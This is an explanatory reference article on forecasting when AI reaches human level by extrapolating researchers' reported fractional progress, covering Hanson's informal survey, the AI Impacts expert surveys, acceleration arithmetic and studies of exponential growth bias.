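# Extrapolating research progress rates in fields that are accelerating

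## What does it mean to extrapolate a field's rate of progress?

Extrapolating a field's rate of progress means forecasting when it will reach a goal by assuming that its average pace so far will continue. The forecaster estimates what share of the distance the field has covered in a known number of years, then calculates how long the rest will take at that pace. By this reasoning, a crew that has dug two kilometres of a ten-kilometre tunnel in one year can expect to finish in four more. In artificial intelligence (AI), the goal is usually human-level performance, and since 2012 a handful of surveys have asked researchers how far their own areas have come towards it.

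Progress in a research field is harder to measure than progress on a tunnel, which has a length in metres. The method also assumes that the pace stays the same, but most of the AI researchers who have been asked since 2016 say that progress in their area has sped up.

### Hanson's proposal

The economist Robin Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he presented a paper at UAI, a conference founded by specialists in probability, and the other talks led him to assess the previous two decades of progress. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that AI had come 5–10% of the way from its level twenty years earlier to human-level abilities, at least in the probability-related areas he knew best. He had noticed no acceleration. Over thirty years, he thought it fair to say that progress had slowed, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book was such a large advance.

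A few colleagues at the conference who had worked in the field for twenty years roughly agreed. Hanson concluded that if their estimate was typical of AI, then at current rates there was "at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries". He suspected that it was typical, and for the next five years he asked experts he met at workshops and talks the same question. His forecast has hardly changed since. He later told The Blaze that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would probably not arrive until 2150.

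### The question and the arithmetic

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, turned Hanson's conversational question into an item on the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Katja Grace and John Salvatier ran the survey with three collaborators in 2016, polling researchers who had published at two large machine learning conferences. AI Impacts has repeated it since, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) kept almost all of the earlier questions word for word.

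AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* preserves the wording. Participants first named the AI research area in which they had worked longest and gave the number of years. They then had to picture three levels of progress in that area:

- A: "Where the area was when you started working in it"
- B: the level the area has reached today
- C: where it would have to be for AI software to have roughly human-level abilities at the tasks the area studies

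Survey participants estimated what fraction of the distance from A to C the area had come so far. In a follow-up question about acceleration, they divided their years in the area into two halves and said whether progress had been faster in the first half, faster in the second, or about the same in both.

Hanson asked about progress over a fixed period of twenty years, so he spoke only to people who had worked in their field that long. In the ESPAI, each participant judges progress over however long they have worked in their area, which may be three years or thirty.

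Write f for the fraction a researcher reports, the *fractional progress*, and τ for the researcher's years in the area, the *tenure*. The average rate over that time is f/τ per year. The distance still to go is 1 − f. Dividing the distance by the rate gives the time remaining:

τ(1 − f)/f

This forecast is called *constant-rate extrapolation*, and the number it gives for one researcher's answers is that researcher's *implied time*. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* calculates the same figure differently. It divides the years already spent by the fraction of progress made to get the total time needed, then subtracts the years already spent.

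If a researcher reports 10% progress in 20 years, the area has moved half a percentage point a year and has 90 points to go, which implies another 180 years. A report of 5% implies 380 years. Hanson's range of 5% to 10% therefore gives 180 to 380 years by this formula, though his post gives only the looser estimate of "at least a century".

The forecast is sensitive to small differences between low answers. For a researcher with a tenure of 20 years, answering 6% instead of 5% shortens the forecast by 67 years, while answering 51% instead of 50% shortens it by less than one year. Few people can tell 5% of the way to human-level robotics from 6%, so a single low answer gives an unreliable date, though it still indicates that the goal looks far off. At 100% or more, there is no remaining progress to forecast, and AI Impacts left such answers out of its calculation.

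The method can give early dates as well as late ones. Hanson's estimates run to centuries because of what his respondents told him about f, but a large f over a short tenure gives an early date. People who expect rapid progress reason in much the same way. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, observes that AI went from "dumber than a child" to expert level within a few years in many domains. It argues that the gap from experts to beyond the top geniuses is smaller and so should take less time to cross, as it did in chess and Go.

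### What the forecaster has to assume

The simplest way to extrapolate is to assume a constant rate of progress. *Acceleration* here means that the rate of progress, measured on a stated scale, rises over time. An area that keeps accelerating will reach human level earlier than the date extrapolated from a constant rate, and one that keeps slowing down will reach it later. AI Impacts makes the same point about its own figures and calls the extrapolation naive.

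The words "on a stated scale" matter because the fraction of a distance covered depends on how the distance is measured. In an invented example, speech recognisers get 64% of words wrong when a researcher enters the area and 8% wrong twelve years later, while human transcribers get 4% wrong. Measured in percentage points, the area has covered 56 of the 60 points needed to match humans, or 93% of the distance, and the formula gives about ten months for the rest. Measured in halvings of the error rate, it has made three of the four halvings needed, and the formula gives four more years. If each halving took four years, progress was steady when measured in halvings but slowing when measured in percentage points, with gains of 32 points, then 16, then 8.

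Both counts are legitimate, and ESPAI did not tell participants which to use. In nearby questions about what drives AI research, it did warn them that progress in AI capabilities is "an imprecise concept" and asked them to go by their natural understanding of it. So two researchers could agree on every fact about their area and still report different fractions or disagree about acceleration.

The goal against which progress is measured also has to stay fixed. Hanson saw this problem early and clarified in his post that people should judge a field as they had conceived it twenty years before. In hindsight, one can always draw a field's boundaries around whatever succeeded, which makes its progress look better than it was. But *AGI Timelines* (2016), a reply to Hanson on the blog Bayesian Investor, points out that AI was immature twenty years earlier and that many of its subfields were probably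 dead ends. Some changes of direction are fads and some are "increased wisdom". Slow progress in a direction that researchers were right to abandon is poor evidence about progress in the direction they took instead. The ESPAI question refers only to the tasks "studied in this area", so participants whose area has taken on new tasks since they joined must decide for themselves which ones count.

The last assumption connects single areas to AI as a whole. The ESPAI mainly aimed to date the arrival of *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), defined as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked participants to set aside tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether automation is feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. Level C in the question about progress covers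 only one area, and means roughly human-level ability at that area's tasks. To connect the two, AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level.

The forecast can vary greatly depending on which areas have to succeed, as a made-up example shows. Suppose five researchers, each with a tenure of 20 years, report 50%, 25%, 10%, 5% and 1%. Their implied times are 20, 60, 180, 380 and 1,980 years. Someone who thinks success in the fastest area will be enough should expect human-level AI in 20 years, someone who uses the median in 180, and someone who thinks every area is necessary in 1,980. The definition of HLMI covers every task, so taken literally it implies the longest of these times, unless a method developed in one area also solves the others.

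Hanson thinks broadly capable AI needs progress in most areas. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, he estimated that half of the subfields would take two to four centuries to reach human level at past rates, and he expected broadly capable AI to take longer still. His reasoning, given in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), is that minds are smart because they contain a great many tools, each good for a limited range of things, and that most of the value in any toolkit lies in the specific tools and little in the most general ones. If that is right, no single breakthrough can replace the slow work in all the other areas.

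The reply in *AGI Timelines* depends on what "subfield" means. If it means a set of tasks that AI must master, such as vision or language, then the median subfield's progress is a sensible guide to when AGI will arrive, and the slowest areas may matter even more. But if a subfield is an approach to building intelligence, the median tells us nothing about that date, because a few good approaches can make the rest obsolete, as neural networks were then doing to genetic algorithms (programs that improve candidate solutions by imitating natural selection). Hanson's respondents came from both kinds of subfield and gave fairly similar answers, which *AGI Timelines* counts somewhat in his favour. Against him, AI Impacts suggest that some of the subfields that matter for general intelligence may not exist yet, so nobody can report progress in them.

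I think this is the weakest part of the method for any field whose goal is a general ability, because a survey of separate areas cannot establish how they combine.

### Outside and inside view

Hanson called his estimate an "outside view calculation". A forecaster taking the *outside view* looks at how similar cases went in the past, while one taking the *inside view* works from the details of the case at hand, such as the plan, the people and the foreseeable obstacles. For example, a team estimating how long it will take to write a school curriculum takes the inside view if it studies its own outline and members, and the outside view if it finds out how long other teams took. The forum entry *Inside vs. outside view* attributes the distinction to a 1993 article by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo.

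Surveys of AI experts usually ask directly when AI will reach human level, which invites an inside view. According to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), surveys before 2016 that asked for the year by which this was 50% likely produced medians between 2035 and 2050. The same overview gives two reasons to suspect that such answers are too optimistic. People who think a project is promising are more likely to join it, and people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take (the planning fallacy). Questions about past progress should be less affected by both biases, and they stay closer to what researchers know firsthand.

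Another defect of direct answers is that they change with the question's wording. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) found a median of 40 years to an even chance of HLMI. Other participants, who were first asked about particular occupations, gave a median of 90 years to an even chance that machines could do all occupations. But HLMI cannot come first, because machines that can do every task can also do every occupation.

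Hanson explains such contradictions with construal-level theory, a psychological account of how people think about near and distant things. People rely on simple theories and neglect messy detail when asked about AI in general, decades ahead, but they remember everything that still does not work when asked how far their own problems have moved in twenty years. He says a veteran who watches AlphaGo beat a Go champion can list the simplifying assumptions that made the task easier, while a newcomer may think the goal is almost in reach. This is a good reason to ask veterans but a weaker reason to take their fractions at face value, since someone who has spent twenty years on unsolved problems may well undercount the solved ones. AI Impacts adds that converting years of experience into one percentage is difficult and introduces further errors.

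It is also doubtful how much optimism in the direct forecasts needed correcting. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a discussion post on Nick Bostrom's book about machine intelligence, found that researchers who work specifically on general intelligence made more optimistic predictions than other AI researchers. The post estimated that this kind of selection shifts the median by a few decades at most. Hanson's method, by the post's estimate, put human-level ability in a typical area about 200 years away. Selection could explain part of the gap between that figure and the direct forecasts, but not most of it.

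Constant-rate extrapolation provides only a limited outside view. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), notes that people use the term "outside view" for both trend extrapolation and reference class forecasting, which takes the frequency of an event from many similar cases, but he lists the two separately. Constant-rate extrapolation is a form of trend extrapolation. It projects a field's own history forward without comparing it to other fields that have already reached their goals, so the track record of forecasts based on many finished cases cannot be used to support it. *AGI Timelines* looked to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock for a way to choose between Hanson's approach and the direct surveys, but found only the advice to balance inside and outside views.

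Hanson himself said in 2019 that past experience is a guide as long as the field keeps the same kind of problems, tools, people and incentives.

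## How far do researchers say their own areas have come?

Between 2012 and 2017, Hanson collected about 15 answers to his question about twenty years of progress. Twelve were 10% or less, which implies centuries of further work. Machine learning researchers answered much the same question in 2016, and their answers implied a median of 40 more years. In the 2023 survey, the median was 19.

### Hanson's conversations

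AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists each researcher's answer. The most common was 5%, given by five people, including Melanie Mitchell for analogical reasoning and Jeff Legault for robotics. Claire Cardie said 20% for natural language processing, which implies that the rest would take 80 years. Thore Husfeldt gave the lowest figure, less than 0.5% for explanations that humans can understand. At that pace, the rest would take about 4,000 years.

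In constraint satisfaction problems, such as timetabling, a program must find values that meet many conditions at once. Boi Faltings and Henry Kautz both said that the field was already past human level, so there was no remaining progress toward that level to extrapolate. Faltings thought it had got there twenty years earlier.

AI Impacts calculated a median of 372 years from 2020. The formula gives the same number for a 5% answer from 2012, which works out to 380 years minus the eight that had passed by 2020. Because so many people answered 5%, leaving out Faltings and Kautz's answers for constraint satisfaction, or ranking them as the fastest, changes the median by only about two years.

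Nine of the answers included a view of the trend. Four people saw acceleration, three saw no change and two saw a slowdown. AI Impacts' list still opens with the statement that only one person saw acceleration. That was correct when the list first appeared in December 2014, but three more people reported it in 2015 and 2016.

### The fraction question in the ESPAI

The 2016 survey sampled a defined population rather than people met by chance. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace and her collaborators contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the NIPS or ICML conference in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. To keep the survey short, the organisers gave most questions to a random subset of participants, so only 111 people answered the one about fractional progress.

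AI Impacts used 107 of those answers and dropped four that reported 100% or more. Dropping only the fastest areas makes the median slightly later than it should be. Restoring all four would move the median two places toward the fast end of the ranking.

The participants named 42 areas, including speech recognition, robotics and "machine learning". The median implied time was 32 years from 2020 among those who named machine learning or deep learning as a whole, and 44 years among those who named something narrower. AI Impacts found this order surprising, since machine learning as a whole can hardly reach human level before its parts do. The gap deserves little weight because the published group sizes, 69 and 70, add up to 139 instead of 107, and because three of the four implied times above 1,000 years came from people who had named the broad field.

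The survey also missed some areas that Hanson had covered. Its participants all came from machine learning conferences, and none reported on analogical reasoning or knowledge representation, which Hanson's respondents had put at 5% and 10%.

AI Impacts repeated the survey at the same two conferences in 2022 and received 738 replies from about 4,271 people contacted. Its report, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, gives a direct forecast for HLMI but no extrapolation from the fractions.

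The 2023 round was much larger. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). They wrote to 20,066 people who had published at any of six venues in 2022 and offered them $50 to take part. They described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong opinions about AI risk would have little reason to join or stay away. They received 2,778 responses, or 15% of the working addresses. The median projection was that an area would reach human level in 19 years.

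It is not quite clear whether those 19 years run from the survey or from when participants started working in their areas. The appendix to the 2023 paper gives only the first step of AI Impacts' calculation, which divides tenure by the fraction of progress to get the total time since the participant started. The main text compares the result with forecasts that run from the survey date, so the team may have subtracted the years already worked without mentioning it. If they didn't, the time remaining is closer to 14 years, because the median tenure was five.

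The rules for dropping answers also changed. In 2023 Grace and colleagues threw out three answers below 0 or above 100. Under this rule, answers of exactly 100% stayed in, whereas in 2016 they did not. Three other participants reported zero progress, which would have meant dividing by zero, so the team replaced each zero with a tiny positive number, giving implied times of billions of years. Three such values would make a mean useless, but they barely affect a median, which depends only on rank.

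Taking 19 years at face value, the extrapolated date moved from 2056 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the 2023 survey. If every area had kept its earlier pace and the same people had judged it in the same way, the date would not have moved. So progress sped up, the participants were different, or they judged differently. The four added venues are not an obvious cause, because participants who had published at the original two conferences held views very similar to those of the whole sample, at least on the direct forecasts.

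A fourth round followed in December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the researchers received 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations (10%) and analysed 1,580 of the replies. The report covers the direct forecasts but does not mention the fraction question. The round probably included it, since AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods describes the questions as almost entirely identical every year.

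Those who answered may differ from those who did not. For 2023, Grace and colleagues looked up public details of 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 sample, because those companies publish less and less at the venues the survey draws from. These gaps could bias the fractions in opposite directions. Highly cited researchers tend to have long careers, and in 2016 the answers of people with long careers implied later dates. People at the leading companies, however, may see faster progress than others do.

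### Extrapolated and direct forecasts

The ESPAI also asks some participants directly for the date of HLMI, and asks others about *full automation of labour*, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table shows the date by which each milestone has a 50% chance of being reached, counted in years from the survey except in Hanson's row. Where a source states only a calendar year, the figure is calculated by subtraction.

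| Survey | Replies | Median implied time | HLMI, asked directly | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 2012–2017 | about 15 | 372 (from 2020) | – | – |
| ESPAI 2016 | 352 | 40 | 45 | 122 |
| ESPAI 2022 | 738 | – | 37 | 142 |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 | 19 | 24 | 93 |
| ESPAI 2024 | 2,052 | – | 18 | 74 |

In 2016 the two methods agreed even more closely than the table suggests. The 45 years come from averaging everyone's probability distributions. Among participants who named the number of years to a 50% chance of HLMI, the median was 40 years, as mentioned earlier, which is the same as the median implied time.

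This match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the direct answers vary so much with wording that almost any extrapolated figure would have been close to one of them. In 2023, participants who were given a probability and asked for the number of years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away. Those who were given the years and asked for a probability put it 34 years away. The figure for full automation of labour was 93 years. The implied time of 19 years is close to the shortest of these, but 34 or 90 years would also have matched one of them.

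We also shouldn't expect the median area to reach human level at the same time as HLMI, which covers every task. Grace and colleagues see no fixed link between the two, but think it would be surprising if most researchers expected their own area to reach human level much earlier or much later than AI as a whole. That seems too strict. If the typical area needs 19 years and a few harder ones need 90, both the implied time and the forecast for full automation could be right.

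### Why the two methods once disagreed

Before 2016 the two methods gave inconsistent results. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 about high-level machine intelligence, using their own definition of the term. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) gives 2040 as the overall median date for a 50% chance of reaching it, and 2050 as the median among highly cited authors. Meanwhile, Hanson's respondents were reporting that their areas had come 5% or 10% of the way in twenty years. To cover the rest in about 35 years, an area at 10% would have to move five times as fast as before on average, and an area at 5% eleven times as fast.

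Grace's *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (2015) lists nine possible explanations, several of which concern how Hanson gathered his answers. His sample was small and may have happened to include slow areas, or researchers who are hard to impress. He asked in conversation, and his modest view of the field may have influenced the answers, since they agreed with it. Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, answered after attending one of Hanson's talks. People willing to estimate a fraction may also differ from those willing to name a date.

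The 2016 survey tested these suspicions by putting both questions in writing to people from the same population, without Hanson present, and the gap between the resulting dates disappeared. So asking for a fraction does not by itself produce a later date than asking for a year. But the survey also changed other things, mainly the areas covered and the length of the participants' careers. When AI Impacts kept only the eight respondents with at least twenty years in their area, the median rose to 142 years, counted from 2020. That is much closer to Hanson's 372, but eight people are too few to show what explains the remaining difference.

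Another explanation on Grace's list, and one Hanson would agree with, is that direct forecasts are too optimistic because they encourage researchers to take the inside view. If this were the main cause, though, the gap should have persisted in 2016, when researchers were still asked for direct forecasts. The fractions may have become optimistic as well. AI Impacts suggests that less experienced researchers may overestimate the significance of progress. Agreement between the two methods cannot rule this out, since people who are excited about their field will probably both report a large fraction and name an early date.

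Grace also considered how both sets of answers could be right. Researchers might expect a few fast areas to produce human-level AI without help from the others. On Hanson's numbers this does not close the gap, because even Cardie's 20% for language implies 80 years, and constraint satisfaction had passed human level without producing general AI. Or researchers might have expected acceleration for reasons that did not show in their account of the past. This could close any gap, but it cannot be checked from the two answers alone.

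Her most interesting explanation is about scales. Suppose that an area's performance doubles every five years and after twenty years stands at 10% of human level. A researcher who thinks of steady doubling as a steady pace would report roughly 10% progress and no acceleration. By the constant-rate formula, reaching human level would then take about another 180 years. But the remaining tenfold gain takes three and a third doublings, or about 17 years, so the same researcher could forecast human-level AI within two decades without contradiction.

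Grace's remaining two explanations are that one question or the other is hopelessly difficult, so that the answers to it mean nothing.

### Can anyone judge the fraction?

Norvig told Hanson that in twenty years speech recognition and machine translation had gone from not usable to usable, but that deeper question answering still had far to go. In searching for a relevant page or fact, he said, machines had far surpassed people in recall (the share of relevant items they find) and did fairly well on precision (the share of their results that are relevant). AI Impacts could not fit this answer into its table, though it is probably the most informative in the collection. It contains no percentage because producing one would mean deciding how much weight to give translation relative to question answering.

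People who did give a percentage must have made some such decision, and they did not all make the same one. Kautz put progress in language at 10% where Cardie had said 20%, so their implied times differ by a century. Francesca Rossi reported 10% and a slowdown for "constraint reasoning", while Faltings and Kautz considered constraint satisfaction finished. The labels are not identical, and Rossi may have had a wider set of tasks in mind. The trouble with the question is that each respondent decides where to put level C.

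The ESPAI's larger samples average out some of this disagreement between individuals, but not errors that most participants share, such as a preference for round numbers. For someone with the median tenure of five years, an answer of 20% gives an implied time of 20 years, while 25% gives 15 years. The headline result could therefore move by several years if participants favored a slightly different round number.

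The answers to a neighbouring question are another reason for caution. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with half as much of some input, such as funding or researchers' effort. They received many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspected that some participants had misunderstood the question. Participants asked about their area's progress also had to give a percentage for something that has no agreed unit.

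AI Impacts describes two precautions against wording effects. The team asked test respondents to think aloud as they took the survey, and it asked participants about several topics in more than one way. However, the team used the two framings that produced HLMI forecasts of 17 and 34 years for the questions about dates and not for the fraction question, so it is unknown how much wording affects answers to the fraction question.

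In 2015 Grace suggested comparing the two styles of question on similar predictions that people could check sooner. The 2023 ESPAI asked when AI would be able to do 39 specific tasks, including folding laundry and assembling a LEGO set from the instructions. If some participants instead estimated how far AI had come on the same tasks, and over how many years, researchers could compare the two sets of forecasts on goals close enough to show which was more accurate.

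## How wrong does the estimate become when progress accelerates?

If progress keeps accelerating, constant-rate extrapolation can overstate the remaining time by a factor of ten. An answer of 10% progress in 20 years implies another 180 years at a constant rate, but only 16 if the rate doubles every five years. AI Impacts reports that 67% of participants in the 2016 survey said progress in their area was accelerating. The formula, table and worked examples that follow are this reference's own calculations, not survey results.

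### The arithmetic of a rising rate

Let the distance from A (where the area stood when the researcher began) to C (human level) be 1, so the area has covered f and has 1 − f to go. Let R be today's rate of progress, and suppose the rate grows by a constant proportion g a year, compounding continuously. The rate then doubles every 0.693/g years, or about every ten years if g is 0.07.

The rate s years ago was Re^(−gs). Adding up the rate over the whole tenure τ gives the progress so far:

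f = (R/g)(1 − e^(−gτ))

Today's rate must therefore be:

R = gf/(1 − e^(−gτ))

In the next T years the area will cover (R/g)(e^(gT) − 1). It reaches human level when this equals the remaining distance, 1 − f. Substituting R and solving for T gives the time remaining:

T = (1/g) ln(1 + ((1 − f)/f)(1 − e^(−gτ)))

When g is close to zero, 1 − e^(−gτ) is close to gτ, and ln(1 + x) is close to x for small x. The g's then cancel, and the formula reduces to τ(1 − f)/f, the constant-rate forecast.

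In the earlier example of 10% in 20 years, suppose the rate doubles every ten years. It has then doubled twice during the researcher's tenure, so e^(−gτ) is 1/4. The remaining distance is nine times the distance covered, so the expression inside the logarithm is 1 + 9 × 3/4, or 7.75. This is also the ratio of the area's rate when it reaches human level to its rate today, so getting there takes just under three doublings, or about 30 years.

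The table applies the same steps to other paths. Each one covers exactly 10% of the distance in 20 years.

| How the rate changes | Today's rate (% of the distance per year) | Years left if today's rate continues | Years left if the pattern continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.50 | 180 | 180 |
| Doubles every 20 years | 0.69 | 130 | 49 |
| Doubles every 10 years | 0.92 | 97 | 30 |
| Doubles every 5 years | 1.48 | 61 | 16 |
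| Rises in a straight line from zero | 1.00 | 90 | 43 |
| Halves every 20 years | 0.35 | 260 | never |

If the rate rises in a straight line from zero, total progress grows with the square of time, so ten times the progress takes √10, or about 3.2, times as long. If the first tenth took 20 years, the whole takes about 63, of which 43 remain.

In the last row, the area covers 10% of the distance in its first 20 years, 5% in the next 20, then 2.5%, and so on, so its total progress never exceeds 20%. Much milder slowing would also keep it from reaching the goal, as long as each 20-year period brings less than 90% of the progress of the one before. So the constant-rate figure of 180 years is not an upper bound. Hanson had the impression that AI progress had slowed over thirty years, and if that slowing continued, even his forecast of a century or more would be too early.

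Acceleration also makes the forecast much more sensitive to small errors in the growth rate, and much less sensitive to whether the researcher can tell 5% from 10%. At a constant rate, lowering the fraction from 10% to 5% adds 200 years to the forecast. If the rate doubles every five years, the same change moves the forecast only from 16 years to 21, because halving the fraction adds only about one more doubling, which takes five years.

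The error shrinks as the fraction of progress already made grows. An area that has come 50% of the way in 20 years needs another 20 years at a constant rate, but only about five if the rate doubles every five years, a ratio of four instead of eleven. The typical answer in the 2023 survey was close to 20% in five years, which implies another 20 years at a constant rate, or 14, 11 or 8 years if the rate doubles every 20, 10 or 5 years.

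Some of these paths require a large speedup. In the fastest case in the table, the field would cover 14% of the whole distance each year by the time it reached human level, up from an average of 0.5% a year so far. Whether it could sustain such a rise depends partly on its supply of researchers, computing power and money.

### One answer fits many paths

A researcher who reports one fraction and one tenure gives us one equation, the one for f above, with two unknowns, today's rate R and its growth rate g. For any value of g, some value of R satisfies it. All six rows of the table fit the researcher's answer exactly, so one can't tell from it which row describes the area.

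The survey's follow-up question about acceleration rules out only some of the paths. In the four accelerating cases, the second decade brought 1.4 to 4 times as much progress as the first. Researchers on all four paths would truthfully choose the same option, "faster in the second half", although their areas have 16 to 49 years to go.

Even a numerical answer to that question would leave a wide range of possible times to human level. Suppose two areas each covered 2.5% of the distance to human level in the first decade and 7.5% in the second. In the first area, progress triples every decade, so the next two decades bring 22.5% and 67.5%, and it reaches human level after 20 more years. In the second, the rate rises linearly, so the next four decades bring 12.5%, 17.5%, 22.5% and 27.5%, and it needs 43 more years. If the rate stopped rising today in both, the first area would need 73 more years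 and the second 90.

More detail about the past would help tell the first two areas apart, since tripling and a straight-line rise look different over shorter intervals. But even a complete record couldn't show whether the rise will stop tomorrow.

### Two separate errors

When progress has been accelerating, constant-rate extrapolation can underestimate future progress for two reasons. The average rate over the whole period is lower than today's rate because it includes the slow early years, and today's rate may be lower than future rates. Better measurement of past progress can correct the first error, but correcting the second requires an assumption about what will drive future progress.

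The table separates two errors: using the past average rate instead of today's rate, and assuming that today's rate will stay constant. If the rate doubles every ten years, correcting the first error cuts the forecast from 180 years to 97, and correcting the second cuts it from 97 to 30. With a doubling time of 20 years, the second error is larger (81 years, compared with 50 for the first), while with a doubling time of five years the first is larger (119 years, compared with 45 for the second).

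Measuring progress over a shorter, more recent window repairs the first error because it gives a better estimate of the present speed. On the ten-year doubling path, the forecast is 135 years if it uses only the last ten years of progress, 115 if it uses the last five, and 101 if it uses the last one. It approaches 97 as the window shrinks but never goes below it, because the forecaster still assumes that the speed will stay constant.

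Progress over a short window is also harder to estimate accurately. In this example, the last five years contributed 3.9% of the whole distance, and a researcher who estimated 3% would get 150 years instead of 115. One good or bad year can also dominate a window that short.

A recent speed-up may also be temporary. AI Impacts points out that if research is accelerating now but the present is not representative of what comes later, the longer estimates from experienced researchers may be more appropriate. A forecaster who shortens the window during a temporary burst of progress goes from underestimating the future rate to overestimating it.

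### Why people misjudge compounding growth

The constant-rate formula deliberately leaves out compounding, but people often do so without noticing, a tendency psychologists call *exponential growth bias*. This bias could distort both how researchers remember their area's past and how they picture its future.

In the classic test, people see a series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, with one number for each year from 1971 to 1975, and estimate the value for 1980. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is roughly 22,000.

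Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria reported an experiment of this kind in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975). According to Timmers and Wagenaar's summary in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), most participants answered as if the growth rate were about a fifth of its true value when they saw numbers, and about a twenty-fifth when they saw graphs. For this series, using a fifth of the true growth rate gives a forecast of about 400. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

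That experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls it seriously flawed and criticises later researchers for citing it uncritically. He does agree that even experienced researchers easily underestimate exponential dynamics.

*Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (Levy and Tasoff, 2012) provides better evidence. Levy and Tasoff paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers to financial questions and let them use calculators or ask friends. About a third treated compound interest as simple interest, which is constant-rate extrapolation applied to money. At 9% a year, such a person expects one dollar to become $1.90 in ten years, but it becomes $2.37. Overall, 96% underestimated compounding to some degree, and neither age nor education predicted who did better.

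People also misremember growth that has already happened, which is closer to what the survey asks of AI researchers. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The average guesses formed nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 45.7%. Nobody has tested whether AI researchers remember their areas in the same way, but if they do, they will picture the starting point as more advanced than it was, report too small a fraction and miss some of the acceleration.

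Observing a process more often may not improve forecasts of its growth. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students the same growth curves as three, five or seven numbers. Students who saw seven numbers gave forecasts about a third as large as those who saw three. Wagenaar and Timmers favour the explanation that people look at the first few differences between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when the numbers lie closer together. By analogy, a researcher who has watched an area improve year by year might notice less acceleration than one who compares it at ten-year intervals. But the students had only 20 seconds per problem, and researchers have much longer to reflect.

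The bias depends heavily on what people estimate. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) told 459 Swiss students, none studying science or engineering, about a disease that started with 974 cases and grew by 26% a day. One group estimated the number of cases after 30 days. Their median answer was 15,000, but the correct answer is about a million. Another group estimated how long the disease would take to reach a million cases, and their median answer was 30 days, which is correct. Assuming 253 new cases every day, as on the first day, would have given almost 4,000 days.

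The date of human-level AI is also a time to a threshold, so this result suggests that people can estimate such dates sensibly even when they would badly misjudge the level of progress at a given date. But the students knew the growth rate, whereas AI researchers have to infer it from memory. The experiment therefore doesn't show that direct forecasts of HLMI are reliable, though it counts against dismissing them as the product of linear thinking.

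Changes in the growth rate are harder still to judge. Schonger and Sele asked students how many cases the country would avoid by cutting daily growth from 26% to 9%. The median answer was 8,600, but the correct answer was about 986,000. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021), a further analysis of the same experiment, showed that this error was larger than the students' other answers would predict. Forecasters face this type of question when they ask what happens if AI research speeds up or slows down.

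Knowing about the bias is not enough to remove it. Of the students who had to estimate case numbers from a growth rate, 83% believed that most others had guessed too low, yet 90% guessed too low themselves. Changing the presentation helped more. When the students learned that cases doubled every three days, instead of growing by 26% a day, their median estimate rose from 15,000 to 256,000. In *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020) found that people predicted later weeks of the pandemic better from raw numbers than from a graph. In a study by Lammers and colleagues, participants who estimated cases 15 days ahead in five steps of three days gave final estimates 173% higher than those who did it in one step.

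A survey of AI researchers could use these methods by asking how much progress each five-year period brought, or how long the pace of progress takes to double. Even if the answers improved, they would describe only past progress. Wagenaar and Timmers told their students to assume that growth would continue "uninhibited", but growth in a research field may not. A researcher who predicts less progress than continued exponential growth would bring may be showing the bias, or may have good reason to think growth will level off.

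## Do newer researchers report more progress per year than established ones?

In the 2016 survey, newer researchers reported more progress per year than established ones. Relative to the distance remaining, the answers of people with under ten years in their area implied about three times as much progress per year as those of people with ten years or more, and about five times as much as those of people with twenty or more. Some of this gap probably reflects acceleration, because newer researchers have seen only the recent, faster years, but it looks larger than acceleration alone could produce.

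Hanson suggested the comparison in a February 2020 email. He proposed that AI Impacts limit its sample to people with at least twenty years in their field, as he had, or at least check whether time in the field correlated with the rates people estimated. AI Impacts applied the twenty-year limit and published medians for three groups, counted from 2020. Adding back the four years it subtracted gives the time from the survey. The last two columns of the table were calculated for this report.

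| Years in the area | Answers | Median implied time from 2020 | Median implied time from 2016 | Progress per year, as a share of the distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 69 | 24 | 28 | 3.6% |
| At least 10 | 38 | 86 | 90 | 1.1% |
| At least 20 | 8 | 142 | 146 | 0.7% |

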